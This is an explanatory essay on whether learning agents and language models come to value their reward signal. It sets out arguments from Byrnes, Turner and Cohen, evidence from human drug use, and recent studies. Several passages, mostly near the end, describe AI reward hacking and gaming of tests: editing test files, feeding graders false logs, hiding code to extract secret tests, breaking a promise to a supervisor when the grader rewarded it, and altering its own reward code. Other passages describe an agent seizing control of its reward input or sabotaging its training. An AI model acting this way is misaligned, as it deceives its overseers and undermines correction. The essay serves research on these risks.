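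Under any of these mechanisms, an infant could value its mother only as a predictor of something else, just as a full feeder is valuable for its pellets. In Harry Harlow's experiments in the 1950s, infant monkeys spent most of their time clinging to a cloth-covered figure even when a bare wire one supplied the milk. This is evidence that milk isn't the only source of a mother's value, but soft contact may itself be a reward. To find out whether an infant values its mother apart from what she predicts, an experimenter would have to remove the milk, the contact and every other comfort, wait until the infant no longer expected them, and see whether it still sought her out.

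## Whether trained agents come to value the reward signal

Learning can attach value to a mother, a flavour or a full feeder by strengthening whatever was active in the brain when reward arrived. It might also attach value to the reward signal itself, if the agent knows enough about its own workings to have a concept of that signal. Most of the arguments about tampering rest on the assumption that the agent already aims at reward. But an agent that learns from reward could end up aiming at something that usually came before the reward, such as food in the feeder. It would then have no reason to use a filter that turns the camera image green.

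### What learned values apply to

Steven Byrnes, who applies neuroscience to AI safety, gives one account of whether trained agents come to value the reward signal in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. The agent he describes learns a predictive model and a value function, and it plans by imagining outcomes and rating them with the value function. It cannot query its reward function about an imagined outcome, so it has to experience the outcome to find out what reward follows.

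The two functions also take different inputs. On Byrnes's account, the brain's hypothalamus and brainstem compute reward partly from signals sent directly by the body, such as how much it lacks salt. Reward can also depend partly on learned forecasts, so when the body lacks salt, just planning to eat a salty cracker may produce some reward. The value function takes concepts in the learned model as input, so a person can want only what they can conceive of. When the reward differs from the prediction, a simple learning rule adjusts the value of whatever the person was thinking about.

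Byrnes expects the concept of reward to gain some value, since the learning rule will sometimes give it credit for an unexpected reward. But concepts learned earlier have an advantage. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1. Years later she learns that eating sweets also sets off certain signals in her brain. By then she fully expects the reward, so the prediction error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the new concept gains no value. Psychologists call this blocking. Animals that already expect a reward after one cue learn little about a second cue added to it. Timing may also matter, if the learning rule gives credit mainly to what came just before the surprise.

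Byrnes therefore expects the agent to have a weak drive to wirehead, meaning that it wants more reward, all else being equal, but not a strong drive, meaning that it wants only reward.

The feeder robot shows how an agent could know about a shortcut and not want it. Suppose the program again rewards green images, with one reading per visit and the same costs as before. Before anyone brings a filter, the robot learns that a full feeder is worth 0.9 on average and an empty one 0.2. It then learns that a filter would turn the image green and that green brings reward. If it rates plans by the values it learned for full and empty feeders, filling the feeder is worth 0.6. Fitting the filter leaves the feeder empty, so the robot rates that plan at 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, even though it would receive 0.95.

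This lasts only while the robot stays away from the filter. If it fits the filter by accident, it receives more reward than it predicted, and "filter on" starts to gain value. If the robot corrects a fifth of its error each time, after four tries it rates the filter at about 0.62 and prefers it to filling the feeder. Similarly, Byrnes has no craving for an electrode now, but he thinks he would become addicted if he used one.

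An agent that foresees this change in its values has a further reason to decline. Byrnes says he would not mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Someone who judges the electrode by what they care about today, as Hibbard judged methamphetamine, will count such a loss against it. This safeguard is similar to the one in designs where the agent judges plans by its current reward function, except that no designer built it in. It also has the same drawback, since Byrnes expects such an agent, by default, to sabotage the process that trains it.

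### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with reward will probably not produce a reward optimiser. He uses the term for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's parameters θ directly so that it becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned reward. In the simplest version, after the network takes action a in response to observation o and the reward is R, the change is

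Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | o),

where π(a | o) is the probability that the network gives to that action, ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and α sets the size of the step. R determines how far the parameters move. The network need not receive R as an input, and nothing in the formula requires it to represent reward at all.

Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is then processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot may later work out what the button does. It would then know that pressing the button would make it more likely to do so again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because it would clear no rubbish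 if it ended up only pressing the button.

Turner argues that training selects for agents that want reward no more strongly than for agents that want something that always accompanies it. This answers the objection that training, by selecting for agents that get a lot of reward, should also select for agents that want it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but very few people aim to do so.

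This reply works as long as the task and the reward coincide. If the robot can reach a filter during training, an agent that pursues reward by any available means will collect more of it than an agent that cares about food, and training will favour the first agent. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that encounter the shortcut only after their values have formed. Turner partly accepts this, and advises keeping the button away from a robot until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

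Another objection is based on proofs that certain learning methods eventually find the behaviour with the most reward. Turner points out that if such proofs applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to get it. The proofs don't apply to real agents because they require the agent to try every action, and a real agent that did so even once would soon kill itself.

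Turner's essay has two limits that matter for current systems. In a note added in 2023, he restricted it to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model. A program that searches possible futures for the one with the most predicted reward is coded to pursue reward, regardless of its training. Turner has also withdrawn his argument that agents will form other values first because they won't think about reward early in training. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, which training can strengthen like any others. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one unprompted.

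### An agent that asks where its reward comes from

The feeder robot leaves the filter alone because its value function is wrong. A perfect one would rate the filter at 0.95, and the robot would fit it. Byrnes accepts this and thinks designers might have to keep the value function inaccurate on purpose, just as he is content for his own to be inaccurate about electrodes. But people who build learning agents generally try to improve the agents' predictions, and an agent that explores more widely, or reasons better about what it has not tried, will tend to correct the error that keeps it from tampering.

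Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would test what its reward depends on. The podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, describes their main example. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. The agent can find out which by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward will match the number on the paper, which will give the agent reason to control what the camera sees.

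The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends one at a time, along with the ways each could fail:

| Assumption about an advanced agent | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. It forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. | The agent earns its reward through learned habits, without modelling where reward comes from. |
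| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of gathering information rationally. | Designers make it deliberately pessimistic, or keep it close to imitating people. |
| 3. It has no strong initial bias against the idea that reward follows the channel that delivers it. | The agent has only ever dealt with a simple world, such as a chessboard. |
| 4. It can test the idea cheaply. | It cares only about the next few rewards, or has stopped learning. |
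| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it. | The agent and its operator work inside a sealed room. |
| 6. It can beat less capable agents in a contest, if winning is possible. | It is not much more capable than the people trying to stop it. |

The first four assumptions lead to the conclusion that the agent would run the test with the piece of paper. The other two lead to the conclusion that the result would be catastrophic, because an agent that has learned to want the number on the camera gains from ensuring that nobody can ever interfere with that number.

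A small calculation shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 work together. Suppose honest work keeps the number at 0.9, a sheet of paper could show 1, and holding up the paper costs 0.05 in lost work. If the agent gives probability p to the camera explanation and has N steps ahead of it, the test is worth making when

p · N · (1 − 0.9) > 0.05.

That takes just over 50 steps if p = 1%, and 500 million if p is one in a billion. An agent with a long future will therefore test even an unlikely idea, but one with a short horizon or a strong enough bias will not. Cohen thinks a chess program would have such a bias, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory that involves a planet, a computer and a memory cell.

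An agent may not need the experiment. Cohen's example supposes that the camera has always read the box correctly, but when there is food in the feeder, the lamp still shows red on a tenth of readings, and the robot gets no reward. A robot that could look into the feeder would learn from these errors that its reward follows the lamp.

The designer could try to teach the agent the right explanation by holding up paper during training and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that the agent can adjust the camera explanation so that reward is the number on the camera unless someone has pressed the button. This exception makes the explanation more complicated, and he leaves open whether enough such exceptions would lead the agent to reject it.

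Cohen also replies directly to Turner, using the example of an agent that has to play a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to use its early attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and then do more of that. Cohen considers this the same as deliberately maximising reward. He finds it implausible that an agent could become better than any person at collecting reward in unfamiliar settings without trying to.

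The example shows that a versatile agent has to pay attention to reward, which Turner's rubbish-clearing robot never does. But an agent can use a score as evidence of what it should do without wanting the score for its own sake. A student may study old exam marks to learn what counts as a good essay without wanting to change them. Agents with either motive would play every game the same way until they could alter the scoreboard, so we cannot infer from success at the games which motive training produced. Cohen's best reply is that training never penalises an agent for wanting the score, and that such an agent has something to gain from altering the scoreboard once it learns that this is possible.

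### How an agent divides up the possibilities

The dispute so far places an agent's values in its reward function or its value function. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that for people and other animals, how an agent divides the world into states is also part of what it values. In the standard theory, reward is a number that arrives at a certain time, while learned values belong to actions in particular states. An agent therefore has to divide the world into states before it can learn those values.

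Aronowitz gives the example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings and conscious opinions agree. But when she plans a meal, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different dinner. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her old life, because they shape the options she considers.

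Masha may have a habit of thought left over from values she no longer holds, but whether that description is right hardly matters for predicting what an agent will do. The feeder robot sorted its visits by whether the feeder was full. Suppose a second robot has had the same visits and rewards but sorts them by the colour of the image, so it learns that green is worth 1 and red is worth 0. Both robots know what the filter does.

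| Plan | Robot that sorts by the feeder's contents | Robot that sorts by the image |
|---|---|---|
| fill the feeder | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| fit the filter | 0.15 | 0.95 |

With the same reward function and learning rule, one robot came to value the filter and the other did not. Cohen's third assumption is partly about this difference, since an agent that groups situations by what is in the feeder is, in effect, biased towards one explanation of its reward. Inferring hidden states could therefore protect an agent even when its reward does not depend on its beliefs, because the agent can attach learned value to something other than the signal.

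The protection is fragile for the same reason as before. If the robot that sorts by contents tries the filter, it gets an unexpectedly large reward while the feeder is empty. If it has no separate category for "empty, with filter", it will attribute the extra reward to "empty" and may stop filling feeders. Aronowitz also limits her claim to agents that cannot consider every possibility in full detail. In some theories of ideal rationality, how an agent divides up the possibilities doesn't affect what it should choose.

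### Drugs and simulated lives

People's behavior is the best available evidence on whether a capable learner wants its own reward signal, and both sides cite it. Byrnes and Turner point out that most people know drugs can be intensely rewarding but do not take them. *Comparative epidemiology of dependence on tobacco, alcohol, controlled substances, and inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) reports that in a US survey of people aged 15 to 54, 1.5% had ever tried heroin and 16% had tried cocaine.

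The low figure may not count against the idea that learners seek reward wherever they know it to be. Someone who wanted only reward might also avoid heroin, because it can lead to withdrawal, prison and an early death.

*Vietnam veterans' rapid recovery from heroin addiction* (Robins, 1993) looks back on a study of American soldiers who came home from Vietnam in 1971. Almost half had tried narcotics in Vietnam, where heroin was strong and cheap, and about a fifth had become addicted. Men who would probably never have touched heroin at home took it when it was easy to get and the alternatives were boredom and danger. Much ordinary abstinence therefore seems to depend on circumstances, which gives some human evidence for Cohen's assumption about experiments that require little sacrifice.

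The addicted men's low relapse rate after they returned home fits Byrnes's view better. Only 5% relapsed within ten months, and 12% within three years. They knew from experience how rewarding heroin was, but that knowledge did not make it the main aim of their lives. Heroin was harder to get in the United States, but it was available. The men had also returned to jobs, families and places where they had never used it, and values learned in one setting may not carry over to another.

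The survey found that 23% of people who had tried heroin had become dependent on it, compared with 17% for cocaine and 32% for tobacco. The higher figure for tobacco shows that dependence isn't determined only by how intense the pleasure is. These numbers fit an account in which reward trains values gradually and competes with existing values, and they show that in a sizeable minority of users the training overrides those values. Turner counts such people as the strongest evidence that an agent can come to value reward itself. But addicts often describe wanting a drug they no longer enjoy, which isn't quite the same as wanting reward.

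Cohen explains human restraint differently, arguing that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because they have inborn goals. Many people remember being attracted to others before anyone had touched them romantically, so they cannot have learned that desire from earlier rewards. If many of our goals come directly from evolution, our lack of interest in stimulating our brains with electrodes is weak evidence about how a machine that learns everything from reward would behave.

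He is right that people are an unreliable guide to such machines, but the example does not establish that inborn goals bypass reward. Inborn circuits could issue reward in response to certain faces or bodies, as other circuits do for sweetness, and people would then quickly learn to value them. Byrnes's account allows for this. Neither side has evidence that distinguishes an inborn goal from an inborn reward in this case.

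Drugs act on the brain's reward circuits, so they resemble tampering with the reward function. A convincing simulation would be closer to tampering with that function's inputs. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, asked respondents a version of this question, and 84% said they would not connect.

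De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the question. He told students to imagine learning that their present life was a simulation and asked whether they would stay in it or leave.

| What they were told about their real life | Share who would stay in the simulation |
|---|---|
| nothing | 46% |
| they are a prisoner in a maximum-security jail | 87% |
| they are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

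Half of those offered a life in Monaco outside the simulation chose to stay, which suggests that many people mainly want to keep the life they have. Nearly everyone would have left if people cared only about contact with reality or only about the quality of their experiences. This weakens Nozick's result as evidence that people value reality for its own sake. It fits the idea that people judge a changed future by their present attachments, since someone in a simulation is attached to the people in it. However, the groups were small and were responding to hypothetical stories, and nobody knows how many people would decline a working machine after trying it.

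But Turner himself guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. If so, people do give some weight to how things feel, which fits the weak drive that Byrnes describes.

### What trained language models follow

Language models now provide evidence of a more direct kind, because researchers can change what a model believes about its reward and watch what it does. Counting how often models cheat is less informative. A model that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests can pass them dishonestly in different ways:

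| What the model does | What it interferes with | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers | nothing outside its own program | gaming a misspecified reward |
| edits the test files | the rule that decides the reward | reward-function tampering |
| shows the grader a false log of its work | the information the grader relies on | reward-input tampering |

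Of these behaviours, only the false log resembles a filter over a camera, because it changes the information the grader receives. A model that writes code to recognise the tests does not hide that code from the grader, which checks too little. None of these behaviours reveals a motive. A model might skip difficult tests because training strengthened that habit, even if it has no representation of a grader.

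In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to identify the motive behind a model's behavior. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automated grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other set, their preferences are swapped. If the copies then behave differently, the direction of the difference indicates whose preference the model follows. The preferences must conflict because a model that learned only what the grader preferred might infer that users preferred it too.

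They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The preferences were about trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions followed the grader's preference more often when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, so later versions had not merely become more responsive to any preference they read about.

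They also tested a more important case than quotation marks, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found that it could finish its coding job only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the job | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
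| late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases, the documents described the company's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version was therefore honest mostly when it expected honesty to score well. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report.

Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On a simple style choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, had learned something broader than how to edit test files.

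Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method work, so finding no effect on a new model would be hard to interpret. Training on the documents might also change more than the model's beliefs. The study covered a single o3 run and mostly short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker on some sets of tasks than others. Faults in the documents could exaggerate the grader's influence at any one point, but the same documents cannot easily explain why that influence grew.

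Højmark and colleagues also cite consistent evidence from other groups. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models trained on coding tasks sometimes wrote that they intended to cheat. The testing organisation METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its submissions to extract information about secret tests during a 2026 evaluation. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is better evidence than written reasoning that the representation affects what the model does.

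These results count against the expectation that thoughts about reward will stay marginal, but they do not yet show a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they do not distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being changed. In the promise test, the model could earn the grader's approval by finishing the job, and it never had to choose between finishing the job and getting a higher number in the reward register.

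The closest test of that choice so far mostly supports Turner. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that progressed from easily discovered kinds of gaming, such as flattery, to more sophisticated ones. They then gave it access to a copy of its own reward code, which it altered in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This was an older, weaker model, and it was news at the time that it altered the code at all. Africa and Ting's models, which learned to inflate their own grades, could do so much more easily and got no reward for doing the task well.

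A model that tries to satisfy its grader can still be a problem for training, even if it never tampers with the reward code. If its developers penalise it for behaving badly, it may learn only that graders check for that behaviour. Højmark and colleagues see early support for this in a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, where training against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders.
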